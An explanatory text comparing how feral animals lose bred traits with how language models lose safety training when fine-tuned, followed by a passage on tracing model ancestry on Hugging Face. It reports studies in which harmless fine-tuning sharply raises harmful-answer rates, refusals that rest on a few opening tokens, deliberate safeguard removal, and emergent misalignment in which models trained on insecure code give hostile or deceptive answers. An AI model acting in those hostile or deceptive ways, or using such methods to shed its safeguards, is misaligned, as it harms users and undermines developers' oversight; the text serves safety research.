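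### Replacement through interbreeding

Interbreeding with wild animals can replace a domestic variant that every animal carries, whether or not it is harmful. If a share *m* of the parents in each generation are wild immigrants, the variant's share is multiplied by 1 − *m* each generation. It falls from 99 to 1 percent in about 44 generations if one parent in ten is an immigrant, and in about 457 if one in a hundred is.

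A single episode of interbreeding with wild relatives is often enough to bring back a wild trait if selection then favors it. If 5 percent of a population's ancestry is wild, the wild variant starts at a frequency of about 5 percent. Without interbreeding, it might take hundreds of generations for the right mutation to appear.

Selection against a trait and immigration by individuals without it are hard to tell apart when both happen at once. Lahti and colleagues describe mud-dwelling worms that had evolved resistance to cadmium, a toxic metal, at a polluted site. After the clean-up, their resistance fell steeply within 9 to 18 generations. If selection alone cut the resistant share from 99 to 1 percent in that time, resistant worms must have left 40 to 64 percent fewer offspring than non-resistant ones in each generation, which is possible but a very large difference. However, the clean-up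 had also reduced the worm population, and non-resistant worms probably moved in from nearby. If one parent in five had been a non-resistant immigrant in each generation, that alone would have brought resistance below 2 percent in 18 generations.

The same caution applies to any feral population that can breed with wild relatives. It matters less for Poland's feral mink, which regained most of their relative brain size in a little over 40 generations, mainly because their bodies became smaller.

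### What the rabbit genomes show about speed

Domestic variants had often declined in the six feral rabbit populations of the 2024 study. Uppsala University's *From pets to pests* (2024) adds that this pattern was stronger for traits that had become more extreme in captivity. This fits the arithmetic, because a more extreme trait should usually have a larger *s*.

The best-dated case is Australia, where the invading rabbit population dates to 1859, about 160 generations ago at one generation a year. A variant that started at 50 percent and reduced fitness by 10 percent per copy would be practically extinct by now, while one that reduced it by 1 percent would still be at about 17 percent. It is therefore unsurprising that diluted coats have outlasted white and black ones. But as the albino example above shows, a lack of white rabbits is weak evidence about how many rabbits carry the variant,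 which can be determined only by examining their genomes.

Rates are hard to estimate mainly because nobody recorded the founders' genes. The populations have mixed ancestry, so a domestic variant may be rare today because selection removed it or because few of the founders had it. Comparing the variant with the rest of the genome can help separate these two explanations. If a population's ancestry is 40 percent domestic overall, a harmless domestic variant should have a frequency of very roughly 40 percent, and a frequency of 5 percent needs another explanation.

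Chance is one possible explanation. Alves and colleagues estimate that the mainland Australian rabbits they studied trace their maternal ancestry to about five females. They also found that variants that were rare or absent in the source populations tended to be more common further from Austin's estate. The few rabbits at the front of an expansion have many descendants, so variants they happen to carry can become common without being useful. A change in one variant in one population is therefore weak evidence of selection. A change in the same direction in all six populations would be much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce a decline in all six only about once in 64 times. Most variants don't show such a consistent change.

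It is also unclear how much the rabbits needed their wild ancestry. Texas A&M's *How Domestic Rabbits Become Feral In The Wild* says the whole process of going feral appears to depend on it. Yet *Genomic diversity and signatures of selection in meat and fancy rabbit breeds* notes that domestication only slightly changed the frequencies of many variants. Domestic rabbits should therefore still carry many of the wild variants, and selection could in principle make these common again without any interbreeding. None of the study's six populations was purely domestic, so the study cannot show how fast this would happen. The mainly domestic rabbits around Sydney would be a good population in which to investigate this.

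Skulls are even weaker evidence about the rate. Sherratt and colleagues found that feral rabbits' skulls varied about 30 percent more in shape than those of wild rabbits, and they suggest that weaker demands on the body in places without large predators may have contributed. Relaxed selection should let a trait vary more, but the feral rabbits came from a much wider area than the wild ones, so some of the extra variety may reflect geography.

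### Coat colour in Soay sheep

Soay sheep can be studied more closely because researchers have followed individual animals since 1985. *Vitamin D status predicts reproductive fitness in a wild sheep population* reports that the sheep lived for thousands of years on the small island of Soay, and that people moved about a hundred of them to the larger island of Hirta in the 1930s. No one has managed them since, and they have no predators. In the worst winters, more than 60 percent can die. The population also recovers quickly. The University of Edinburgh (2024) reports 2,132 sheep on Hirta in August 2021, up from 1,379 a year earlier.

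Most Soay sheep are dark brown with a pale belly, the ancestral pattern. Some are light brown, and some are the same colour all over, a pattern called "self". *Introgression and the fate of domesticated genes in a wild mammal population* (2013) traced the variants for light and self coats to a more modern breed that interbred with the Soay sheep about 150 years ago. The researchers compared stretches of DNA with those of other breeds and checked the date against simulations of the population's history. The interbreeding created a natural experiment, with recently bred variants competing against older ones on an island without a shepherd.

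Natural selection favoured the stretch of DNA with the bred light variant, but sheep with the other bred variant, self, tended to survive less well.

About one sheep in four is light, and a sheep needs two copies of the light variant to be light, so about half of all copies of the gene are now the light variant. At about four years per generation, 150 years is about 37 generations. A rise from 5 percent to half in that time requires an average advantage of about 8 percent per generation, and a rise from 20 percent requires about 4 percent. The variant's true starting share is unknown, and these estimates are based on a constant advantage, which is unlikely because Hirta's winters vary so much.

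#### Why the light coat may not deserve the credit

Dark sheep have become less common, even though they are larger than light ones and large sheep do better. Gratten, Wilson and colleagues (2008) explain why in *A Localized Negative Genetic Correlation Constrains Microevolution of Coat Color*. Sheep with two copies of the dark variant are large but have lower fitness than sheep with one copy, although the two look exactly alike. The cause seems to be other genes close to the colour gene on the same chromosome, which lambs usually inherit with it.

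This also counts against the idea that a warming climate has made dark coats less useful. In The Independent's *No rhyme or reason for black sheep's lighter coats*, the Sheffield geneticist Slate replies that two groups of sheep with the same dark coat differ in breeding success, so the coat itself cannot be responsible. A bred trait can spread in a feral population because of genes next to the one that causes it, so we may learn little about the trait from a measured *s* for the variant.

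#### A trait that declines while its gene spreads

The self pattern is recessive. Gratten and colleagues (2012), in *Selection and microevolution of coat pattern are cryptic in a wild population*, found that self-coloured lambs were less likely to survive, although those that reached adulthood bred more successfully than other sheep. Their lifetime fitness was still lower, and their share of the flock fell from 1985 to 2008, even as the genetic variant for the pattern became more common.

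A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sheep have two copies of the self variant and 320 have one. The variant then accounts for 400 of the 2,000 gene copies, or 20 percent. If 30 of 1,000 sheep later have two copies and 380 have one, the variant has risen to 22 percent, even though the number of self-coloured sheep (those with two copies) has fallen by a quarter.

Sheep with one copy had become more common than random mating would produce. To test whether this was luck, the researchers simulated variants passing down the generations at random, and chance alone did not produce changes as large as the real ones. If sheep with a single copy do best, selection will not remove the variant. For example, if sheep with two self copies have 20 percent fewer offspring than sheep with one, and sheep with none have 5 percent fewer, the variant's frequency settles at 5/(5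 + 20), or 20 percent.

The trend may not last, since it covers only 23 years, or about six sheep generations, on the single island of Hirta. In 2021, the University of Edinburgh counted 337 adults on one part of Hirta, of which 16 were self-coloured. Someone judging by coats alone would probably have assumed that self-colouring was a bred trait that was disappearing.

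## What happens to a model's trained behaviour when others fine-tune it?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained behaviour within minutes, even when the new data are harmless and the person doing the training does not intend to change how the model handles dangerous requests. Most of the evidence concerns refusal, which researchers can easily test by sending a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and counting how many it fulfils. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards deliberately and cheaply. Accidental loss is the closer parallel to feral animals, though, because escaped animals become less tame without anyone intending it.

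### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but customers could fine-tune it through OpenAI's service. The main data set, Alpaca, consists of everyday instructions with answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After a single pass through Alpaca, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. A second instruction set, Dolly, had a similar effect on both models.

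They suggested two reasons. New training may overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that a model becomes less harmless when trained on a data set like Alpaca, which consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers.

Later studies found the same effect in newer models and with more specialised data. *SafeCOMM* (2025) fine-tuned models on telecommunications material, as a phone company might. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used as few as 100 Alpaca examples for fine-tuning.

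| Study | Model | Harmless data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| *SafeCOMM* | Llama-2 | Telecom data | 5.0% | 36.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |
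| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, adapter only | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, adapter only | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 44.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different judges, different training settings and partly different requests, so they don't show that models became four times as fragile between 2023 and 2026. Guo and colleagues trained harder, going through the data five times with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) two and a half times the one used for Llama in 2023. They also used smaller batches, meaning they averaged each adjustment over fewer examples. The 2023 study found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

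Training this hard also damages the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 percent, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69 to 55 percent after 100 examples and to 28 percent after 5,000. Few people would knowingly publish a model in that condition. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, since it lost less than 5 points on the exam while its harmful answers rose from 7 to 64 percent.

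The adapter results probably matter more in practice, because many people train adapters without changing the original weights. Training an adapter on 100 examples did not weaken Llama's refusals, but training one on 5,000 weakened them greatly. Qwen's result after 5,000 examples was much better, at 9 percent.

Some of the variation is noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two models and found that their safety scores often changed substantially with details such as the random seed of the training run or how much randomness was allowed in the answers. A difference of a few points from a single run therefore means little, but a rise from 6 to 75 percent is too large to dismiss as noise.

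### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation for the loss is that safety training changes little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. (A token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of a word.) The post-trained Llama began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

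The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent for the base Llama and from 85 to 1 percent for the base Gemma. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and a passage that begins like a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe just by making those opening words more likely.

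The researchers tested this by comparing the probabilities that the base and post-trained models gave to each successive token of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for the rest. Ordinary training practice could well produce this pattern. People who write example answers don't start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it seldom produces a harmful continuation for raters to mark down.

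If later fine-tuning makes the model more likely to open its answer differently, safety training does little to keep the rest of the answer from being harmful. The problem persists, although *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training method can extend the effect of safety training well past the opening words.

Guo and colleagues found further signs that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's ability to refuse intact. They gave one version of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training with about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless ones. It then fulfilled 60 percent of harmful requests, but only 2 percent when they made its answers start with a refusal phrase. In a version with only 256 extra safety examples, the refusal phrase lowered the figure less, from 86 to 35 percent.

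They also converted the model's state at each layer into scores for possible next words. After fine-tuning, words of refusal still gained in score through the later layers, but words of compliance gained more. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing, which is unsurprising because the final layer's state determines the next word almost by itself. The survival of the refusal signal in earlier layers is more informative. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the model had lost its refusals, much as someone counting coats on Hirta would have thought that the self pattern was dying out while its gene variant spread.

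### Overlap between safety data and new data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the data that taught the model to refuse. They suspected that refusals are fragile when this data closely resembles the data people later use for fine-tuning. A model that has learned to refuse only within a narrow range of text could easily lose that behaviour when fine-tuned on text in the same range.

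Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers made their own assistant. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 conversations mixed with safe answers to harmful prompts. Each version received 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which were either the most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar, or chosen at random. Two examples count as similar if a model represents them internally in similar ways. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of 16,000 messenger conversations with summaries.

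With 5,000 safety examples, the version trained on the most similar ones gave harmful answers to 44.7 percent of requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 39.7 percent for the version trained on the least similar. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the rates were 39.0 and 35.7 percent. The largest gap, 10.3 points, was in the larger Llama-2-13B. Some comparisons did not fit this pattern: with only 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worse after Alpaca than the most similar one, and in one test with openly harmful data, the less similar selection did worse.

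Overlap seems to affect how much a model loses, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss. Even the 7B version with the least similar safety data went from about 7 to 40 percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much, since a version that received all 7,774 examples ended at 32 percent. A version with no safety data ended at 55 percent, so some of the effect of the safety training remained after fine-tuning.

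Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They ranked harmless examples by how closely the weight changes they produce resemble those produced by harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples least similar to harmful ones still raised the rate of harmful answers to 53 percent, compared with 76 percent for 100 random examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise reports that some examples do far more damage than others. Choosing data carefully can evidently reduce the loss of safety, but someone who picks harmless data without considering safety should still expect some loss.

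### Elasticity, the closest counterpart of reversion

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it had after pretraining, because the pretraining data set is much larger than the one used for alignment. Alignment is the training that makes a model behave as its developer wants. They call this tendency elasticity. Their proposal is stronger than the two explanations above, neither of which requires a model to return to earlier behaviour. It is the closest idea in the study of models to naturalists' old belief that escaped livestock return to their wild form.

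The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If the model gives a token probability *p*, a compressor can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that fits a text better therefore compresses it to a smaller size.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller data set that someone adds later. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The theorem is:

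dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*), where *k* = |D₁| / |D₂| and *l* = |D₃| / |D₂|

The vertical bars stand for the size of a data set, and Θ means the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. As the added data grow, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 100,000 times as much.

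Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Both feel the same pull, and the stiffer one stretches less. In their notation:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKL(P ‖ Pᵢ)

P is the distribution of the model's output, and Pᵢ is the distribution of text in data set i. ΔKL, the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, corresponds to how far a spring stretches. The size of the data set corresponds to the spring's stiffness. The force, F, is the same for both data sets.

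The result is weaker than the word "elasticity" suggests. Both rates in the theorem are positive, so the added data also worsen the model's fit to its pretraining text, though much more slowly. A model could lose its alignment in this way without coming any closer to its base model. The theorem also describes a single model that compresses all three data sets together, whereas someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually trains on the new data alone. Finally, the theorem depends on an assumption about how the probabilities of different texts are distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation.

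#### What the experiments tested

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model is easier to train backwards than forwards. They fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved three successive snapshots of each. They then trained later snapshots on the output of earlier ones (backwards) and earlier snapshots on the output of later ones (forwards). In all 27 comparisons, backward training had the lower loss, meaning the model fitted its training data more closely. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss between the first and third snapshots was 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards, but some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss may also mean only that the earlier snapshots produced more predictable text, which is easier for any model to fit.

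In the second set of experiments, the researchers used film reviews to test what they call rebound. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B to write positive reviews, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive examples began with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. After the steep fall, their scores levelled off. The researchers found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers. The initial fall was steeper in larger versions of Qwen, which they tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining.

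These experiments used data that directly opposed the earlier training. A model trained on gloomy reviews would write gloomy reviews even without elasticity, although elasticity might help to explain why the most cheerful models fell furthest. The rebound tests don't show what harmless data would do. The levelling-off doesn't establish that the models returned to an earlier state, because two models can have the same score for cheerfulness and differ in nearly everything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also 400 times larger than the largest Qwen model in the size comparison, so the trend with size may not continue that far.

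#### Whether models go back the way they came

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether reversing a model's fine-tuning fully restores its original state. It trained models on one data set, then reversed the training until their behaviour scored the same as at the start. The models still gave the first data set a higher probability than the base model did, and the difference was generally larger when the first training had lasted longer. Models that had trained longer at first also relearned the behaviour faster. The paper describes these results as compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards the pretraining data does not explain them by itself. American weedy rice is a fair comparison, because it sheds its seeds like wild rice but still carries the domestic version of *sh4*.

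Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model's weights change during fine-tuning. They first computed a "danger" direction, in which the weights move when a model trains on harmful answers, and a "safety" direction, in which they move during additional safety training. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset. The weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction either way.

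Like the feral rabbits' skulls, the model seems to have lost a bred trait by changing in a new way rather than reverting. If fine-tuning simply undid the safety training, we would expect the weights to move backwards along the safety direction. This test is suggestive at best, because the researchers derived that direction from their own safety training, not the developer's. The harmless training also used the same basic method as the training on harmful answers, which may explain some of the overlap between them.

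### What published derivatives have lost

Laboratory experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but not what has happened to the models people publish, whose makers may have trained them more gently or tested them before release. Han and Takahashi (2026) examined some of these published models in *Safety Direction Adapter*.

Han and Takahashi began with a census of Hugging Face in January 2026 and collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models. They narrowed these to about 1,300 by searching for keywords related to fine-tuning and safety, then used an AI model to assess how well each model's description documented its purpose, training method, data and safety. They hand-picked a varied group from the better-documented models and kept two families for the main study, based on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They deliberately included some models whose makers had set out to weaken refusals. Han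 and Takahashi point out that, because of this selection, their averages cannot be used to estimate how much of its trained behaviour a typical derivative on Hugging Face has lost.

Each derivative was compared with the developer's post-trained model on 15 public tests, grouped into four scores from 0 to 100: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and general knowledge and reasoning. On average, the eight models in the Llama group scored 4.9 points lower on refusing harmful requests and 9.5 points lower on general knowledge and reasoning. The four Qwen derivatives were slightly better than the original at refusing harmful requests, but they scored 20 points lower on answering harmless ones because they wrongly refused many more of them.

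The eight models in the Llama average include the base model, which the researchers counted with the fine-tunes although it never had any safety training. It scored 17.5 points below the post-trained model on harmful requests. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Two others differ from the post-trained model by 18.3 percent in the weights that the study compared, exactly as much as the base model does. This suggests that their makers started from the base model, in which case these two never had the post-trained model's refusals. The remaining five lost 0.9 points on average, and one of them improved by 6.2 points.

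These five derivatives therefore stayed close to the post-trained model and far from the base model. This is very different from the collapse in the laboratory, and it is evidence against a general tendency to revert. But I would not put too much weight on so few models, and the measurements are rough. Even the developer's own post-trained Llama scored only 56 on harmful requests, so its score had less room to fall than a larger model's might. One of the five lost only 1.9 points even though its maker had tried to remove its refusals, so the tests may not detect such changes well. The three AI judges that rated the answers all agreed on only 22 percent of a set of nearly 276,000.

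#### Restoring what was lost

Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the derivatives. They used the developer's post-trained model to compute a small adapter that strengthens refusal. Anyone can attach this adapter to other models of the same family without further training. It recovered about 55 percent of the average loss across the four scores in the Llama group and about 36 percent in the Qwen group.

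The results behind these averages were mixed. The Llama models gained 8.5 points on harmful requests after losing 4.9, so they ended up stricter than the original. They also refused slightly more harmless requests than before the repair. Three of the eight models did worse overall with the adapter than without it. The adapter recovered only 10 percent of the average loss in derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it made the average slightly worse in derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers had also built the adapter with prompts from the same tests they later used to judge it, although the prompts themselves were different. The adapter seems to give these models a new tendency to refuse rather than restore their old one.

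Retraining worked better in the laboratory. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, which made them stop refusing harmful requests, and found that retraining on 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0 percent. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The models mostly kept their general ability, though one dropped 11 points on a reading test. The rate of harmful answers does not measure whether the repaired models also refuse requests they should answer.

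Adding safety examples during fine-tuning rather than afterwards had a weaker effect in the 2023 study. Mixing 250 of them into the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and mixing in 1,000 did not lower it further. Before the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rate was 5.5 percent.

The repair takes only 10 examples, which suggests that the fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but has stopped acting on the difference. If fine-tuning had erased whatever refusals depend on, restoring them would probably take more examples.

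### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour well outside that task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This wider change did not appear when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have also depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

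Narrow fine-tuning can change behaviours that nobody was targeting, much as breeding foxes only for tameness also changed their bodies. This probably happens because the affected traits share an underlying mechanism. In animals, the leading candidate is the neural crest. For models, Guo and colleagues cite work suggesting that narrow fine-tuning breaks safety when it disturbs internal features that several behaviours depend on.

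As in rabbits, traits in models don't always change together. Even refusal weakens unevenly. In the 2023 study, after harmless fine-tuning, both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama were consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with harmful requests in other categories. One published Qwen derivative, which its maker had trained to use software tools, became 18 points better at refusing harmful requests and 30 points worse at answering harmless ones. Both changes probably reflect a single trait, a greater readiness to refuse anything. But other derivatives lost general ability while their refusals stayed about the same.

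Such links are easier to study in models than in animals because researchers can take identical copies of a model, change one feature of the training data and compare the results. Betley and colleagues did this by varying the reasons for wanting flawed code. Researchers cannot raise the same rabbit again under different conditions to test whether its coat colour depends on its tameness.

### How the speeds compare

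Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples five times over, in batches of 20, updating its weights 25 times. The share of harmful requests that the model did not fulfil fell from 94 to 25 percent. If carriers of a gene variant for a bred trait had a tenth fewer offspring, selection would take about 36 generations to reduce the variant's frequency from 94 to 25 percent.

The two numbers count different things. Selection acts only on existing differences, so if every animal in a feral population carries the domestic variant, hundreds of generations may pass before a useful mutation appears. A training update doesn't need an existing alternative, because it moves all the weights at once towards whatever fits the new data. A model that refuses every harmful request on the list can start fulfilling them after a few dozen updates. Guo and colleagues did their training on a single graphics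 processor, and a run this short probably takes minutes.

A model can still lose trained behaviour much as a population loses a bred variant, slowly at first and then quickly, so an early check can be falsely reassuring in both cases. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, its safety score at first fell only from about 5 to 4, although the weights were changing quickly. Later the weights changed more slowly, but the score fell below 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model tolerates small changes to its weights and fails once the weights leave a safe region. A bred variant under constant selection against it also seems stable for a long time before it collapses, but this is because few animals lack it at first.

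Of the ways animals lose bred traits, the closest in speed to fine-tuning is change within one lifetime, as when a farm animal's first offspring grow up outdoors and turn out much wilder. But an animal's experience doesn't alter the genes it passes on, whereas every copy of a fine-tuned model contains the change.

The rabbits on Thomas Austin's estate kept changing without human involvement, so it makes sense to ask how much a feral population changes in a century. A model's weights stay the same unless someone modifies them, so the time since its release does not determine how much of its trained behaviour survives. That depends on how many people fine-tune it, how heavily they train it, and whether they add a few examples of refusals at the end of the training.

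## What do modified models inherit from their parents?

A derivative starts as a copy of its parent's weights, so it inherits the parent's abilities and faults except where further training changes them. It is harder to find out what survives several rounds of modification by different people, because the only records covering most of a model hub are uploaders' descriptions. A model can also have more than one parent, through merging, and can pick up traits by training on the output of a model that contributed none of its weights.

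### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees. Uploaders can add a tag that names the model they started from and gives the type of derivative, and the researchers followed these tags from child to parent. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models. The original had 18 children, 5 of them fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the tree still reached five generations. Some lines of descent on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations.

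The researchers then measured how alike related models are by comparing their metadata, a short structured record of each model's licence, languages, task and other tags. Their method counts the terms in each record, gives rare terms more weight, and scores each pair of records from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). They used only fine-tunes for this part, so that every model had a single parent.

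Members of the same family were much more alike than models paired at random. But siblings, meaning two fine-tunes of the same model, were on average more alike than a parent and its child. Random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each fine-tune altered a random tenth of its parent's traits, a child would share 90 percent of them with its parent but only about 81 percent with a sibling, because the siblings would mostly have changed different traits. Siblings are more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation among models is fast and directed.

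Some of this direction may come from how the records are kept. A fine-tune has a tag that marks it as one, and an original model doesn't, so siblings may share terms that their parent lacks. Many uploaders also use the same software, which fills in part of the record. The pattern held in six versions of the measurement. Three of them used model cards, which are longer descriptions, but software generates many of those too.

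#### Licences, languages and documentation

Laufer and colleagues also followed individual traits. The licence changed in about 48,000 of 320,065 inheritances (14.98 percent). Most changes went from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive or "copyleft" ones, the latter requiring derivatives to stay open. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

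To test how consistent the direction of licence changes was, the researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84 percent of the changes followed that order. A ranking chosen to fit the data would agree with more than half of the changes even if there were no real trend, but probably not with 84 percent.

Some of these changes may breach the original licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal enforcement. Much the same pattern could arise if uploaders carelessly pick a familiar licence without reading the parent's. An uploader only has to type a name into a form to list a new licence, and nobody has to approve it.

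Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. Their model cards were about 5,000 characters shorter, roughly half the length of their parents' cards. About 30 percent of derivatives had a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

All of these traits come from descriptions that uploaders wrote or let software write. The study didn't test the models, so a fine-tune whose record lists only English may still answer in Portuguese. The records also don't include whether a model refuses harmful requests. The study therefore can't show that safety behaviour declines from one generation to the next, and the loosening licences aren't evidence that it does. Han and Takahashi did test behaviour, but only in a few small families. The shrinking model cards do affect safety in practice, because each new user has less information about what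 earlier users did to the model.

### Founder effects

When a new population descends from a few individuals, it carries whatever gene variants those few happened to have. Biologists call this a founder effect. The rabbits of mainland Australia, for example, trace their maternal ancestry to about five females.

In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) looked for the same effect in Laufer and colleagues' data by tracing how the ability to handle images as well as text spread through families of language models. Fine-tuning rarely gave text-only models this ability. Of their 22,928 recorded fine-tunes, only 50 (0.218 percent) were image-text models. Of the 1,063 fine-tunes that could handle images, 94.5 percent had a parent that already could.

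A few of those parents were very popular. When people fine-tuned one image-text model into another, they started from Donut 28 percent of the time and from one of three models 49 percent of the time. People later chose a wider variety of parents.

These figures depend on the same voluntary tags. About 60 percent of image-text models had no recorded parent, but Cebrian points out that many of them probably contain a text-only model joined to an image-processing component, so their ancestry goes back further than recorded. The 0.218 percent figure measures how often ordinary fine-tuning adds the ability to handle images. This seldom happens because adding that ability usually requires a new component and a lot of new data.

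Chance also played a smaller part than it did with the rabbits. Thomas Austin's relatives sent the rabbits they could catch, while people using a model hub can choose any model on it. Their choices look more like those of dog breeders who all want puppies from the same champion. The risk is similar, since any hidden fault in a champion, or in a model that half of all makers start from, passes to a large part of the next generation.

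### Recovering ancestry from the weights

Hugging Face neither requires nor checks the tag that names a model's parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60 percent of models there lacked information about their ancestry. They tried to work out ancestry from the weights alone, as geneticists do with DNA when an animal has no pedigree.

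Their method first measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. Fine-tuning moves weights only a little, so parents and children are close together, and in one test family the distance corresponded almost perfectly to the number of parent-child links between two models. Distance doesn't show which model came first, so the method also counts unusually large or small weights. Their number tends to grow during pretraining and shrink during fine-tuning, so the model with more of them is probably the parent. A standard algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

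The method found between 83 and 100 percent of the correct links in test collections of 105 image models, depending on how the researchers had fine-tuned them. It also reconstructed the published history of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one mistake. But it assumes that each model has one parent, and the user has to specify which models are still in general training and which are specialised fine-tunes.

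Later tools handle more kinds of modification. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares samples of a model's weights with a library of well-known base models. In a test on 15 published models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 whose parent was in the comparison set and made no false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a July 2025 dispute as a reason for building it. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative, and there was no neutral party to repeat the analysis.

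In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) used another weight-based measure to check 101 parent tags on Hugging Face, which held 3,265,679 models by November 23, 2026. The weights contradicted two of the tags outright. In some other cases, the listed parent was related to the model, but another model was a much closer match. Eight uploads listed the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights were about a hundred times closer to its base model.

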